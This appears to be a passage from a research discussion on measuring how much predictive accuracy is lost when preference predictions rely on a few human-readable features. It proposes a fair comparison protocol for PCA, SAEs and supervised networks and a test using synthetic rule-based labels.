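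The unavoidable loss of accuracy from readability is the difference in accuracy between the best possible predictor and the best possible one that uses only a limited number of readable features. Experiments can compare only the predictors that researchers have managed to build. Suppose that a network has an AUC of 0.80 and the best ten readable features found so far reach 0.68. Another set of ten might reach 0.75, so the gap of 0.12 may overstate the unavoidable loss relative to this network. Finding a readable set that reached 0.80 would show that readable features can match the network, but repeated failures to find one can't prove that none exists.

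A fairer measurement would compare the accuracy of readable features alone, with equal inputs and equal numbers of features:

1. Every method receives the same texts, including the prompt, and uses the same split into training and test examples.
2. Each method supplies the same number of features, all with descriptions that reach the same fidelity on held-out examples.
3. A checker marks which test examples fit each description, and these marks replace the activations, so that no unnamed information gets through.
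4. The same kind of model predicts the outcome from the marks, and researchers report its AUC for several numbers of features, such as 5, 10 and 20.

None of the comparisons of PCA, SAEs and supervised networks meets all these conditions. The stage-by-stage comparison by Movva, Peng and colleagues comes close because it measures accuracy from written descriptions, but it follows only one method.

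The test would also need to exclude descriptions that restate the outcome. A reward model's score is a single feature that keeps all of the model's accuracy, and "gives the better answer" might describe it well enough to pass. Readable features would then appear to lose almost no accuracy, even though the description doesn't explain what makes an answer better.

To estimate how much of the loss comes from the methods, researchers could create labels from a known rule. For example, a language model could rate each pair on ten named attributes, and a formula could turn the ratings into choices, with some random noise. Ten readable features would then be enough to reach the best possible AUC, so any shortfall would come from the methods or the limited data. If a method lost 0.03 on these labels and 0.12 on people's real choices, its general weaknesses would be unlikely to explain the whole loss.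 The rest could come from preferences that ten descriptions can't capture, or from attributes that are harder to find than those in the rule.
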